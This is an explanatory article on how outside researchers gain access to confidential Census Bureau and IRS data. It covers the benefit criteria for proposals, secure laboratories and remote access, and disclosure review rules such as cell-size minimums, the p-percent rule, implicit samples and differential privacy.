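The Bureau may soon hold more dangerous information, because the administration is considering a census question on each person's immigration status. The answers would be used to apply a rule, proposed on September 10, 2026, that would count only citizens and permanent residents in the population used to divide seats in Congress among the states. House Oversight Democrats (2026) called the plan unconstitutional in an October 30 letter and demanded its withdrawal. Robles (2026) reports in *Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity* that a Commerce official had encouraged the public to comment on it.

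Section 9 would protect the answers to such a question, but a new act of Congress could lift that protection, as the 1942 act did. OPB (2025) reported that 28% of respondents to a 2018 survey were very or extremely concerned that the Bureau would not keep their 2020 census answers confidential. People who fear that an answer could lead to deportation may not return the form, which would make the count less accurate even if the Bureau never released a name.

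## The duty to benefit the Census Bureau and how proposals are judged

Section 23(c) of Title 13 lets the Census Bureau swear in outsiders only to assist its work, so every proposal to use the Bureau's data must explain how the Bureau will benefit. In its proposal guidelines, the Bureau asks whether the "predominant purpose" of the research is likely to benefit its programs.

The duty to benefit the Census Bureau applies only to projects that use the Bureau's data. A researcher who analyzes another agency's records in a research data center need not write a benefit statement, according to *Benefits to the U.S. Census Bureau*, a guide from the University of Michigan's research data center.

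Section 23(c) does not contain the word "predominant," which sets a demanding standard. The word was central to a 2000 agreement on tax data between the Bureau and the IRS, and the Bureau's current documents differ on which projects it applies to. The February 2026 guidelines apply it to every proposal for Bureau data. The benefits policy on the application portal requires every project to document a benefit, but only tax-data projects must show that the benefit is their predominant purpose. For example, a study of why families move might also expose a flaw in a survey question. It would pass under the portal's policy, but a strict reviewer could refuse it under the guidelines because exposing the flaw was not its main purpose. The difference is small in practice because the Bureau takes a generous view of what counts as a benefit.

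### The thirteen criteria

The Bureau recognizes thirteen kinds of benefit, which it calls criteria. A project that uses no tax data needs to meet only one.

| What the project does for the Bureau | Criteria | Example | Open to projects with tax data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that its questions and reports still fit a changing society | 1, 2 | Evaluate new survey questions about grandparents who raise children | No |
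| Makes its data more useful for studying public programs and social conditions | 3 | Build the family measures needed to model who takes part in Medicaid | No |
| Supports or oversees its operations | 4 | Observe interviews on behalf of the agency paying for a survey | No |
| Checks or enriches the data it holds | 5, 7 | Compare two sources that should agree, or link a firm's records across years | Yes |
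| Improves its methods or finds gaps in what it collects | 6, 9 | Show that a survey should question plants and not whole firms | Yes |
| Improves its address lists, business register, industry codes or samples | 8, 10 | Find businesses that are missing from the register | Yes |
| Produces new estimates about the population | 11 | Estimate how pay differs between groups of workers | Yes |
| Corrects for people and firms that do not respond | 12, 13 | Study who fails to answer, and adjust the survey's weights | Yes |

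Some of these benefits can come from research on different subjects. For example, the Bureau sometimes uses age to decide whom to ask about work or schooling. If more people go back to college at 50, its cutoffs will miss them. An economist who notices this while writing about retirement has found something the Bureau can use in its next questionnaire.

Most proposals claim criterion 11, describing the population. The Bureau counts both averages and coefficients, which are the numbers in a statistical model that show how one thing varies with another. An estimate of how much less workers earn after their factory closes would qualify, as would the main result of almost any statistical paper. Hsieh and Klenow's study would qualify because it produced new estimates about American factories, although a reader would not guess that its predominant purpose was to help the Census Bureau.

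The Bureau defends this reading by dividing a survey into planning, conducting, processing and disseminating. It argues that outside research is a form of dissemination because it gives the public estimates that the Bureau's staff did not produce. That is a reasonable view of a statistical agency's purpose, but it means that the duty to benefit the Bureau hardly restricts research that uses no tax data.

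A good proposal also offers a benefit connected to something the Bureau's programs are doing or considering, and a specific analysis that its staff can follow. Work that would help only other researchers is welcome but may not count as a benefit to the Bureau. Its model cases include projects that linked its records on business locations to outside data on mergers and acquisitions, then checked whether known takeovers appeared in its business register. The researchers explored the mismatches and described them in a memorandum for the staff. Economists who study mergers need that link anyway, and the Bureau learns where its register misses changes in ownership.

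### Tax records and the agreement of 2000

The requirement is stricter for federal tax information. This affects most research on firms because, according to the Census Bureau, most of its business data contain some. The Congressional Research Service explains that the tax code lets the IRS share return data with the Bureau only for structuring the census and for related statistical work. The IRS therefore also reviews these proposals to make sure their predominant purpose is to contribute to the economic and population censuses and related surveys.

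Under the February guidelines, a project with tax data must also meet at least two criteria, and the first four don't count. The portal's benefits policy requires only one of the remaining nine, but a researcher would be wise to plan for two. The second benefit is usually an analysis of the data themselves, ideally one that reuses the preparation needed for the main study.

The nine criteria come from *Criteria for the Review and Approval of Census Projects*, an agreement between the Census Bureau and the IRS dated September 15, 2000. It followed a safeguard review (an inspection of how the Bureau protected tax data) that led to the suspension of parts of a joint project with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In July 2000 the Census Bureau sent the IRS descriptions of 40 projects that it was running alone or with other agencies. The agreement sets out the settlement but includes little about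 the dispute, so it is hard to tell how far the IRS had objected to outside researchers in particular.

Before the agreement, the Bureau already expected projects with tax data to benefit its programs, but the Bureau and the IRS had no explicit list of criteria for judging whether they did. Under the agreement, the Bureau would judge whether a project mainly served its programs, and the IRS would judge whether the use of tax data complied with tax law. A project could also benefit other people, as long as the Bureau's purposes came first. In 2000, a project had to meet only one criterion on the list, which did not include the four that tax-data projects now cannot use.

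Under the agreement, the IRS gained seats on the committee that reviewed outside research proposals and six weeks to read them before each meeting. Researchers had to promise a final report on how their project had met the requirement, and the Bureau agreed to tell the IRS how each project had affected the Bureau's programs.

The IRS has since proposed regulations to formalize its existing practice of requiring its director of Statistics of Income to approve every project that uses these tax data (Federal Register, 2024).

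### A trade study from first talk to final report

The guidelines include a sample timeline for a five-year study of foreign trade. The study would examine where imports go after they reach the United States and which regions and industries use them. This requires linking trade records to the Bureau's data on shipments and businesses, and the linking would also improve the Bureau's trade data.

An economist with this project would first contact the administrator of her nearest center. The administrator would probably ask for a two- or three-page overview of the questions, datasets, methods and planned results, and would then comment on several drafts. The center's executive director must also agree to host the project. In the application, she would explain why public data cannot answer her questions, how she will link each file to the others, which equations she will estimate and which results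 she wants to take out. She may not be able to reuse a grant application, because the Bureau warns that proposals written for other purposes often need significant revision.

The sample timeline lists three criteria that the project would meet in its benefits section. New links between trade records and individual plants would enrich the Bureau's data (criterion 7). An estimate of how much the trade records overstate imports at ports would help the Bureau judge the records' quality (criterion 5). The records presumably overstate these imports because goods bound for other places are recorded where they land. The estimates in the four planned papers would describe the population (criterion 11).

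She would submit all this through the Standard Application Process (SAP), which grew out of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 and serves 16 federal statistical agencies and units. According to the SAP newsletter's *A New SAP Portal is Coming!* (2026), the old portal, ResearchDataGov, would freeze on May 26 so that developers could transfer its applications and accounts. Researchers would not be able to start or edit applications, nor agencies to issue decisions, until the new portal's planned launch on June 15. The research company Mathematica took over as the portal's contractor from a consortium at the University of Michigan. By June 22 the Bureau was sending applicants to the new portal, which has a National Science Foundation web address. The links in the February guidelines still lead to the old one.

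At least two subject experts then read the proposal, according to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*. Other staff check it for policy, disclosure risk and whether the data are available. They apply seven tests:

- The project has a statistical purpose.
- It is consistent with Title 13, the Privacy Act and the Bureau's agreements with whoever supplied the data.
- It meets at least one of the thirteen benefit criteria.
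- It will use approved methods to protect respondents' identities.
- It needs restricted data.
- The team can complete it in the time proposed, with data and facilities that the Bureau can provide.
- It supports public trust in the Bureau.

The last test leaves the most room for judgment. A project with a real benefit could still fail because reviewers expect respondents to object to it, which may be one reason the Bureau is wary of sensitive topics.

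The Bureau gives itself at most 12 weeks to decide, though the wider official estimate is up to 24 weeks. Once the Bureau approves the project, she should allow at least another three to four months for her Special Sworn Status. Even if all goes well, she will probably wait six to ten months to see any records.

These are official expectations, and older records show longer waits. The National Research Council's *Expanding Access to Research Data* (2005), a report by an expert panel of the National Academies, found that approval averaged seven months for economic data and up to 20 months for surveys matched with administrative records such as Medicaid files. Those figures came from incomplete data and left out proposals that the Bureau had sent back for revision, so many researchers waited longer. Someone with a two-year grant could have spent most of the two years waiting. The Bureau had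 begun reviewing proposals continuously in 2004, but the IRS, short of staff, still held only three review rounds a year.

The project's clock starts when the first member of the team logs in. The sample timeline divides the trade study's five years as follows.

| Year | Research | Work for the Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locate imports by county and begin linking trade records to shipments, plants and industries | Annual report |
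| 2 | Finish the links and draft a first paper on industries | Annual report |
| 3 | Draft a second paper on regions | Technical report on overstated imports at ports; annual report |
| 4 | Revise the first paper, submit the second and write a third | Technical report on US-Canada trade records; annual report |
| 5 | Write a fourth paper and revise the second and third | Technical report on the limits of a new state imports product; linked dataset; final certification |

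The researcher's annual report describes progress toward the promised benefits. The report is public, so she must leave out any results the Bureau has not cleared. Every project must also produce at least one working paper for the Bureau's Center for Economic Studies and at least one technical report. A technical report may contain confidential figures, and it stays inside the system for Bureau staff and authorized researchers. It must describe the data, programs and steps in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. Four of the nine tasks in the sample's fifth year are reports or files for the Bureau, and the guidelines advise leaving at least three months at the end to finish them.

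The last document is the Post-Project Certification, in which the researcher explains which benefits she delivered, how they differed from those she promised, and how the Bureau might use them. The Census Bureau will not release her final results or let her return as a researcher until she submits it. If she falls behind, she must request an extension at least 90 days before the end date and explain why the promised benefits need more time. Wanting to finish her own paper is not a sufficient reason. If a journal later asks for changes, she can reopen the project up to twice, for up to a year each time, if she explains what new benefit the extra work will bring.

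### Does the Bureau use the benefits?

The requirement helps the Bureau defend itself legally. If someone challenged a professor's access to the records, the Bureau could show what help it had expected from her, the IRS's approval if the project used tax data, and her own account of what she delivered.

Some projects have also produced findings that the Bureau could use. The 2007 edition of the Census Bureau's *Research at the Center for Economic Studies and the Research Data Centers* describes one by Jacob Klerman, Jeanne Ringel and Beth Roth, who matched answers to the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, with California's Medicaid enrollment records. Many people enrolled in Medicaid had not reported it in the survey. Correcting for this lowered the estimated share of uninsured adults in the state from 24% to 21%, and of uninsured children from 18% to 12%. The errors mattered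 because the government used this survey to divide money for children's health insurance among the states.

Klerman and Ringel then looked for the cause. They found that less than half of the underreporting could be explained by people misreading a question about the past year as one about the present. Reluctance to report coverage was a more likely cause. This finding is useful to the Bureau because clearer wording would fix a misunderstanding but might do little about reluctance.

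Another project examined an error in the 2000 census, in which the layout of a question led too many people to report that a disability kept them from working or going out. Bureau staff had identified the error several years before Andrew Houtenville and William Erickson confirmed it. They also found that false reports of work disability became less common as the survey improved and the Bureau used more experienced interviewers.

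The Bureau describes what researchers found in these projects but not what it changed in response. It also chose the examples itself, for a publication meant to show the program's value. They are good evidence that outside research can help the Bureau, but they don't reliably indicate how often it does. The claim of benefit seems to have had at least one practical effect. In 2006 the Bureau's director issued a memorandum acknowledging that research, including outside work at the centers, helps improve its surveys. The Bureau reported in that year's edition that the IRS then became markedly quicker to review projects with tax data.

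The National Research Council panel concluded that the Bureau had interpreted the requirement in a way that "actually impedes furtherance of the agency's mission." The panel thought that a strict test discourages applicants and so reduces what the Bureau learns about its data. It suggested that researchers should qualify if they agreed to tell the Bureau about the quality and usefulness of the data, without having to show that improving the data was their predominant purpose.

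The Bureau still uses the phrase in 2026, but it reads criterion 11 broadly, which gives researchers who don't use tax data much of what the panel wanted. Researchers who use tax data gain less, because they must identify a second benefit and satisfy the IRS.

The broad reading also has a drawback, because researchers may make claims that nobody takes seriously. The Bureau acknowledges in its handbook that for many projects, much of the final certification will be the benefits section of the proposal "written in the past tense". It says this is because most projects deliver what they promised by the methods they proposed. That may be true, but a researcher who treated the requirement as a formality would produce the same document.

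The Bureau's checks do not establish whether a project benefited it. The Knowledge Transfer Officer checks that another researcher could follow each draft technical report and find the files. In the certification, researchers give their own view of how the Bureau might use the work, not a record of actual use. Outsiders can read the abstracts of technical reports, but usually not the reports. The Bureau agreed in 2000 to give the IRS accounts of each project's effect on its programs, and these would be the best evidence.

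It is harder to establish whether the requirement steers research toward the Bureau's interests. The handbook says the Bureau swears in researchers "to further its agenda." The trade study suggests a mild effect, since its author would do extra work for the Bureau without giving up her own questions. A stronger effect would show up in proposals that researchers abandoned, or never wrote, after an administrator told them the benefit was too small. In 1993 an earlier National Research Council panel recommended that agencies keep records of the data requests they refused or only partly met, but by 2005 they had not done so.

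## The secure laboratory and remote access

A researcher who has taken the oath and finished her training can view confidential records but has no ordinary way to copy them. The files stay on servers at the Census Bureau's computer center in Bowie, Maryland. According to the Census Bureau's *Secure Research Facilities* page, she works at a thin client, a terminal that only displays information from the server and sends back her typing and mouse clicks. It has no hard drive. The research data centers themselves hold no census or tax files, so stealing their computers would not expose any.

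### Inside the room

The Bureau issues the badge that opens the door, and the host institution installs an alarm system with sensors. The Commerce Department's security office runs the cameras and inspects each center before it opens and periodically afterward. Except in an emergency, a researcher may not let anyone else in, including cleaners, security guards and colleagues who have forgotten their badges. Two people who arrive together must each use their own badge so that the entry records show who is inside.

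At the terminal she logs in to the Bureau's virtual desktop, which runs on the Bureau's computers, and from there to her project's workspace. The workspace has the usual statistical software, such as Stata, R and Python, but no internet or e-mail. The Bureau bans laptops, tablets and USB drives from the room, and its staff log and monitor what every user does. If she goes 24 days without logging in or changing her password, the system disables her account.

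Printers in the laboratory put a watermark on every page, warning that Title 13 and Title 26 prohibit disclosure. Researchers must log each printout that contains federal tax information and log it again when they shred it. Before leaving, they must shred or lock away everything they have printed or written.

The Census Bureau's 2025 page *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* allows phones in the laboratory only for emergencies. The Bureau's February 2026 handbook also lets researchers play downloaded music on them, but not call, text or go online. Both rules let a camera into the room, so the chance of being seen is what deters a researcher from photographing her screen.

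| Control | Risk it addresses | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals with no hard drive, USB drives or internet | Copying a file or sending it out | Reading the screen and remembering it |
| Badges, cameras and alarms | Entry by strangers, or by someone using another person's badge | A sworn researcher who intends harm |
| Activity logs | Looking up records for private reasons | Lookups that resemble ordinary checking of odd values |
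| Watermarks and print logs | Confidential pages that get lost or mixed with cleared ones | Figures copied by hand |
| A separate workspace for each project | Browsing data outside the project | Misuse of the data inside it |

The Bureau covers the remaining risks with rules it can rarely enforce directly. Handwritten notes count as confidential and may not leave the room, so a researcher who wants to keep hers must type them up and submit them for disclosure review. She may not e-mail an uncleared result from memory, even to a Bureau employee. If she finds at home that she has taken notes with her, she must report it immediately, at any hour.

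Cameras cannot stop a researcher from memorizing one plant's sales and writing the figure down after leaving. Memorizing ten thousand records is impractical, but an investor may want only one company's unpublished sales. The only real protections against this kind of leak are the oath, the penalties and the researcher's honesty.

### Bringing in outside data

Many projects need data that the Bureau does not hold, such as a commercial list of mergers. Researchers cannot load such files themselves. The handbook sets out a procedure:

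1. The researcher checks whether the dataset is already in a shared folder of public data on the Bureau's servers.
2. If it is not, the project's principal investigator signs a form requesting the upload. For data that someone outside the team owns, the researcher also completes an agreement with the owner. For purchased data, she attaches proof of purchase.
3. If the proposal did not list the dataset, she explains how the team will use it, whether and at what level they will link it to other data, which approved benefit it serves and where it fits in the timeline.
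4. She e-mails the form and the data to the administrator. If the data are proprietary, confidential or larger than 25 megabytes, she e-mails only the form and receives a secure link for the upload.
5. Bureau staff review any dataset that was missing from the proposal, then copy approved data into the workspace.

These steps keep a project within its approved scope. They also let the Bureau see in advance which files a researcher plans to combine, which matters because outside data can identify who a confidential record describes. A directory of a county's large plants and their employment would let her tell which census record belongs to which company. The Bureau accepts this risk because many approved studies depend on that link. Once the file has been brought in, the Bureau relies on her to use the match only for the analysis she proposed.

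### Linking people through protected identification keys

Researchers can join two files about people without seeing names. The Bureau replaces the names with a code, called a protected identification key (PIK), that identifies the same person in both files. Its matching system also replaced voters' names with PIKs for the noncitizen voting report.

Suppose an economist has a list of people who took a job-training course and wants to know where they live and work ten years later. Bureau staff run her list through the same system and return it with keys in place of names. She then uses a crosswalk, a file that pairs each record in a census survey with its key, to match the people on her list to their survey records.

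NSF (2026) lists an April 2026 application to use this kind of crosswalk for the American Community Survey, along with the survey itself and decennial census files. The researchers probably want to find the same people in the survey and the census. They plan to work for five years from the Stanford, Rocky Mountain and Duke centers, which they can do because all three connect to the same servers.

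The keys keep researchers from seeing names they do not need and from searching for a person by name, but they do not make the records anonymous. An acquaintance can sometimes recognize someone from their birth date, occupation, family and neighborhood, and each new link adds detail. Matching also fails for some people, probably more often for those with little or no Social Security record, so a linked sample may underrepresent recent immigrants.

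Researchers who work with business records may see actual tax numbers, and the Bureau warns them not to leave an employer identification number in any program they save for a later project.

### Moving program code

Economists usually write much of their code outside the laboratory. To bring a program in, a researcher checks that it contains no data, then e-mails it to the administrator with a short form.

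Taking code out requires more care, because a program can reveal what the researcher saw in the data. A line that drops one company from the sample by its identification number could confirm that the company is in the data, which the Bureau treats as a disclosure. The researcher therefore copies her programs into a dated folder, reads them against a checklist, and removes file locations and data values. If the programs pass a shortened disclosure review, the administrator e-mails them to her. This takes at least a week, or several weeks for the large bundle of programs that a journal may require so others can reproduce a paper. The review should catch careless mistakes, but a dishonest researcher could still hide a few figures among a program's ordinary cutoffs and settings, where a reviewer might not suspect them.

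Bureau staff can also move code directly from one project to another, but they move datasets only if the receiving project already has approval for the same source files and years. Researchers may contribute cleared programs to a shared library on the servers so that later teams don't have to redo the work of cleaning the same survey.

### Working from home

In 2019 the Bureau began to let a small number of researchers connect remotely if their projects used no IRS records, according to Nagaraj and Tranchero. It expanded this pilot during the COVID-19 pandemic. Remote access is now a regular program, but new researchers must collect their badges, attend orientation and begin their first projects at a center.

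She can then apply to work from one room in her home. She takes further training, and the administrator tests her on it. She also signs an agreement that the room meets the requirements and that she accepts the penalties for breaking the rules. If she moves, the Bureau suspends her remote access until it approves the new room.

| | Laboratory | Approved room at home |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Thin client | Her own computer, connected to the same virtual desktop |
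| Internet | None | None while logged in |
| Phone | Allowed, with limits on use | Banned from the room |
| Checks on the room | Badge readers, cameras, alarms and an on-site administrator | Video inspection at least once a year |
| Activity logs | Yes | Yes |

Eligibility for remote access depends mainly on the data. A single ineligible dataset keeps the whole project in the laboratory. According to the Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* page, last revised in April 2025, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics allow remote access. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the National Center for Health Statistics, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and three other partners do not. An economist who links census earnings to health survey records must therefore travel to a center even to work on the earnings alone.

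Tax data were the hardest case for remote access because the Bureau holds them on the IRS's terms. The IRS's *Tax Information Security Guidelines for Federal, State and Local Agencies* (2015) requires agencies that receive tax records to have adequate programs to protect them. Researchers use tax data in the laboratories, so every center must meet the IRS's physical and computer standards, and a home office has no badge reader or alarm sensors. The IRS safeguard review that preceded the two agencies' 2000 agreement also gave the Bureau reason to be cautious.

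The exclusion did not last, and most Census Bureau data are now eligible for remote access, including most files that mix census and tax information. The change matters most for research on firms, which usually depends on those mixed files. The Bureau publishes a list of the datasets that remain ineligible.

### The data security requirements of 2026

The vetting is the same wherever a researcher works. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis asked for comments on it in a notice, "Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data", in the Federal Register's *07/07/2026 Issue* (2026). According to the Learn Laws summary, the notice proposed extending the existing requirements for background checks, nondisclosure agreements and annual training.

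Agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect such paperwork from the public. In their 2023 request for a three-year approval, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis said the forms let them place an applicant in a "trusted category". They collect the forms from everyone who will see the records or any uncleared output, and argued that collecting them less often would weaken security. Nobody had commented on the first notice of the plan, in November 2022.

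The twice-yearly form for updating contact details and travel is more useful for remote work than for the laboratory, because it helps the Bureau confirm that a researcher still lives in the United States. A badge reader records that someone came to a center in Boston, but a login from home is weaker evidence of where the person is. The form depends on honest answers, however, and a background check covers only an applicant's past.

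### Does a supervised room add protection?

Nagaraj and Tranchero write that the American model "guarantees maximum security", though at a significant cost to universities and researchers. They contrast it with countries, especially in Northern Europe, whose agencies let researchers connect over encrypted networks or give them dedicated devices that verify the user by a physical trait such as a fingerprint. These countries show that remote access can be a normal service, not just an emergency measure. But they measured how access affects research, not how often data leak, so their study cannot show whether the American secure rooms are safer than the European systems. Leak counts would also be hard to interpret, because an agency can only count the leaks it discovers.

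Without good figures, the best way to compare the laboratory with remote access from home is to consider what a dishonest researcher could do in each. The virtual desktop would prevent her from downloading files in either place. At home, however, she could break the ban on phones and film records on her screen for hours, and the annual inspection would show only how the room looked that day. In the laboratory she would have to film in front of security cameras and perhaps the administrator. The laboratory therefore gives real protection against large-scale copying.

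The laboratory also helps establish who is at the keyboard. A researcher at home could log in and let an unsworn assistant take over, whereas the laboratory's cameras would record the switch. A fingerprint check would make it harder to lend out a password but would not identify someone who took over after login. A dedicated device would remove another weakness of the American program, that malicious software on a researcher's own computer might capture what appears on the screen.

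The secure laboratory offers almost no more protection than remote access against someone who wants a single fact, because she can remember it in either place. Supervision is also limited, since most researchers can use the laboratory at night and on holidays, when there is little or no staff support and monitoring depends on cameras and logs.

The Bureau's experience slightly favors remote access. It began with projects that used no tax data and later opened the program to most files that contain some, which it probably would not have done if the early years had gone badly. But everyone in the program had first worked in a laboratory, so this record does not show that newcomers would be equally careful. The refusal of six partner agencies to allow remote access is weak evidence against it, since an agency might refuse because it lacks the staff to run the program.

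An oath, a locked-down virtual desktop and activity logs probably provide most of the protection for experienced researchers. The case for having beginners start in the laboratory is stronger, because an administrator there can correct someone who leaves notes on the desk or starts discussing a result in the corridor. The administrator would be unlikely to notice either mistake if the beginner worked at home.

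## Disclosure review: what may leave the laboratory

Disclosure review applies to every table, graph, program and typed note that a researcher wants to use outside the laboratory or her approved room at home. The Census Bureau e-mails her the files it approves and never releases them on paper. If she takes out anything else, she can lose her access and may face prosecution.

### What counts as a disclosure

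The Census Bureau defines disclosure in its handbook as "the inappropriate attribution of information to a data subject", meaning a person or an organization. It distinguishes three forms. In identity disclosure, someone can tell whose record a released file contains. In attribute disclosure, a release reveals a sensitive fact about a particular respondent, such as a company's payroll. In inferential disclosure, a release lets someone estimate a respondent's characteristics closely, and more accurately than they otherwise could.

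A literal ban on inferential disclosure would rule out most statistics. A table of average earnings by occupation helps anyone guess a particular dentist's income more accurately, even if that dentist never answered the survey. The Bureau routinely approves such tables, so in practice the test is how accurately an outsider could use a release to estimate one respondent's answer.

Researchers may not reveal who is or isn't in a dataset. A paper that named the firms in a sample of tax records would show that each had filed a return, even if it gave no figures for them. The rule also applies to places. Some surveys cover only certain counties, so a program that lists the counties in the data could reveal where the Bureau interviewed people.

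### From request to release

Suppose an economist wants to take two tables out of the laboratory for a paper. She puts her request in a dated folder in the project's workspace. The folder contains the tables, a memo describing them and the people or firms behind each estimate, and supporting statistics to show that the tables meet the rules. FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), a handbook for users of the centers, also requires the programs that produced the tables. The supporting files, which stay on the Bureau's servers, give exact counts so that reviewers can check her rounding.

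The project's principal investigator must agree to the request. The center's administrator checks it and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer, a trained reviewer at the Census Bureau who can approve most requests alone. The officer can also ask for changes or refer the request to the Disclosure Review Board, which sets the rules and decides the cases that officers cannot. The Bureau formed the board in 1995 to review all the Bureau's data products before publication, according to a Bureau report on the board's history.

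Officers often refer requests that involve a large amount of output, very small groups, estimates for part of a state or unusual statistical methods. Researchers are usually expected to allow at least six weeks for review, or longer after a referral, and the Bureau will not hurry for a conference deadline. The 2024 handbook advised eight weeks, so the official expectation has become shorter, but neither figure measures how long reviews actually take. If the project also uses another agency's data, that agency reviews the results after the Bureau has cleared them.

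Researchers can get an answer in about a week if they ask to release only the sign and statistical significance of their results. The economist could tell an audience that older firms have higher sales and that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not how much higher the sales are. She could not call the effect "large" or two results "similar", because those words describe size. This route suits early presentations and the extra checks that journal referees request. It is a poor way to report a main result, since a statistically significant difference in sales might be 0.1% or 30%.

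The e-mail with the cleared files includes an approval number. The economist must print it in her paper with a disclaimer that the views are hers and not the Bureau's.

### Small groups and rounding

Every estimate describes a group of records, which reviewers call a cell. FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023), the centers' handbook of statistical rules, sets the minimum cell size at three people, households or firms. When an estimate uses tax data, the IRS requires at least 10 firms or housing units for one state, 20 for a smaller area, and 100 for a ZIP code.

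Researchers must also blur the figures themselves. A true median is usually one person's actual answer, and a maximum always belongs to somebody.

| What a researcher might want to publish | What she can publish |
|---|---|
| The median income | The average of at least 11 incomes around the middle |
| The highest income | Nothing, unless at least 11 people share it |
| A plot with one dot for each firm | A smoothed curve or surface that shows no single firm |
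| A sample of 4,637 people | 4,600 people |
| A coefficient of 0.0314159 | 0.03142 |
| A match rate of 99.9% between two files | "99.5% or higher" |

### When one firm dominates

A minimum count does not protect a firm that accounts for most of a total. Suppose three firms have sales of $900 million, $80 million and $20 million, and the Bureau publishes only the sum, $1,000 million. The $80 million firm can subtract its own sales and estimate its largest competitor's at $920 million, which is only about 2% too high.

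The p-percent rule exists to stop this. Let X be the total, and let x₁ and x₂ be the largest and second-largest values. A cell passes only if

X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the combined sales of all the smaller firms, which is also the error in the $80 million firm's estimate. If p were 10, those sales would have to be at least $90 million. They are $20 million, so the cell fails and the researcher cannot release the total.

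For data from before 1992, the Bureau uses the (n,k) rule, under which the n largest firms may contribute at most k percent of the total. The Bureau sets n at 2, so a cell passes if

x₁ + x₂ ≤ (k/100) × X

If k were 90, the example would fail here as well, because the two largest firms have 98% of the sales.

The two rules can disagree. A cell containing three firms with sales of $500 million, $450 million and $60 million would fail the (n,k) rule with an n of 2 and a k of 90, because the two largest firms have 94% of the total. It would pass the p-percent rule with a p of 10, because the second-largest firm would estimate the largest firm's sales at $560 million, which is 12% too high. The p-percent rule is the better test because it directly measures how well a competitor can guess.

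The values of 10 and 90 are invented. The Bureau keeps the real p and k secret and tells them only to sworn researchers who need them. A likely reason is that a competitor who knew p could improve its estimate. Suppose four firms have sales of $900 million, $80 million, $45 million and $45 million. With a p of 10 the cell just passes, and the Bureau can publish the total of $1,070 million. The $80 million firm subtracts its own sales and learns that the other three sold $990 million. If it also knows that p is 10, it knows that the two smallest firms' combined sales are at least 10% of the largest firm's. It can then divide $990 million by 1.1 to learn that the largest firm sold at most $900 million, which is the exact figure in this case.

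Anyone who checks these rules in the FSRDC methods handbook should rely on the formulas, because one sentence there describes the p-percent rule backwards.

Regression results usually reveal less than totals do. For an ordinary regression on business data that meets certain conditions, a researcher need only show that no firm supplies too many of the observations. Studies of workers need a similar check. In a sample of 1,000 workers, for example, 950 might work for one company and the other 50 for 50 different companies, with all 51 companies about the same size. No company would dominate total employment, yet the sample's average pay would be almost exactly the first company's average.

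### Groups hidden between two tables

Two tables that each pass the rules can expose someone when a reader compares them. Suppose a researcher reports that 500 people earn $50,000 on average and that 497 of them earn $49,800 on average. The 500 people earn $25,000,000 in total and the 497 earn $24,750,600, so the other three earn $249,400 between them, or about $83,100 each on average. Rounding the two reported averages to four significant digits would change that estimate by at most about $1,700.

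The Bureau calls the three people an implicit sample, and researchers must show that such samples meet the usual rules. Three people would just meet the general minimum and two would not, although an officer might still refer a group of three to the board. Researchers must look for implicit samples in their own earlier releases, in other projects and in the Bureau's published tables, as far as they can know about them.

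Rounding helps hide the difference between a sample and a subset of it, since the Bureau would have a researcher report both 500 and 497 as 500. But the sample definitions can still reveal the difference. If the smaller sample leaves out former state governors, readers may be able to identify the three people excluded. The problem disappears when each sample includes people the other omits, because subtraction no longer isolates anyone.

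Implicit samples can also prevent researchers from correcting results they released too early. If an economist publishes average sales and later discovers that two firms did not belong in the sample, the Bureau may refuse to release the corrected average, because comparing it with the original would expose the two firms. The handbook advises researchers to settle their samples before releasing full results, and to report only the signs and statistical significance of their estimates until then.

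### How many estimates one sample can support

Thousands of estimates from the same records might expose someone even if no pair of tables does. Each published figure rules out some combinations of underlying answers. With enough figures, a computer may be able to rebuild many of the records. Statisticians call this a reconstruction attack. An attacker can then link the rebuilt records to files that contain names.

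The Bureau therefore limits how much a disclosure avoidance officer can approve alone. A request must go to the Disclosure Review Board if it would bring the total from one sample above 5,000 estimates, or above one estimate for every 30 people, households or firms in the sample.

| People or firms in the sample | One estimate per 30 | Most an officer can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 33 |
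| 60,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 150,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 300,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Researchers may release one estimate for every 30 people in the data, up to a cap of 5,000 estimates, which applies above 150,000 people. If the same 1,000 people answer a survey every year for five years, they still count as 1,000 unless the researcher reports results by year. A sample of 1,000 allows 33 estimates, which a few regression tables could use up.

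A coefficient and its standard error together count as one estimate. A second standard error, calculated a different way, adds half an estimate, and a curve drawn through 40 points adds 40. If a researcher corrects an estimate and releases it again, both versions count. The totals accumulate across requests, so splitting one request into several does not help, and an administrator who thinks the researcher is trying to evade the limit may recommend rejection. Going over the limit does not automatically lead to refusal, but the wait is longer.

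### Small places and added noise

The Bureau applies its strictest rule to areas with fewer people than the least populous state, currently Wyoming, which has under 600,000. A group of counties counts as one area even if they are scattered across several states, so the rule covers the group if its combined population is below that threshold. The rule also covers implicit samples. For example, a researcher who reports a statistic for all of Louisiana and again for Louisiana without New Orleans has in effect reported it for New Orleans.

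About 4% of counties are large enough to pass the population check on their own, so a national map of county estimates could show only about 100. Most national studies avoid the problem because they report how places differ on average. An economist can estimate how wages vary with neighborhood income across the country without a population check. She needs one if she compares counties that adopted a particular regulation with those that did not, because anyone can look up which counties did. Reporting only the signs and significance of her estimates does not exempt her.

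If the area is too small, the request goes to the Disclosure Review Board, which will probably require noise. Staff design the noise with the researcher for each project, and a new method may need review by an outside expert and approval by the Bureau's chief scientist. Researchers can avoid noise by using certain statistical models that draw on information from larger areas, but the board must approve the model.

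The best-known way to choose the amount of noise is differential privacy. Consider two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a person whom the other leaves out. A randomized method M is differentially private if, for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

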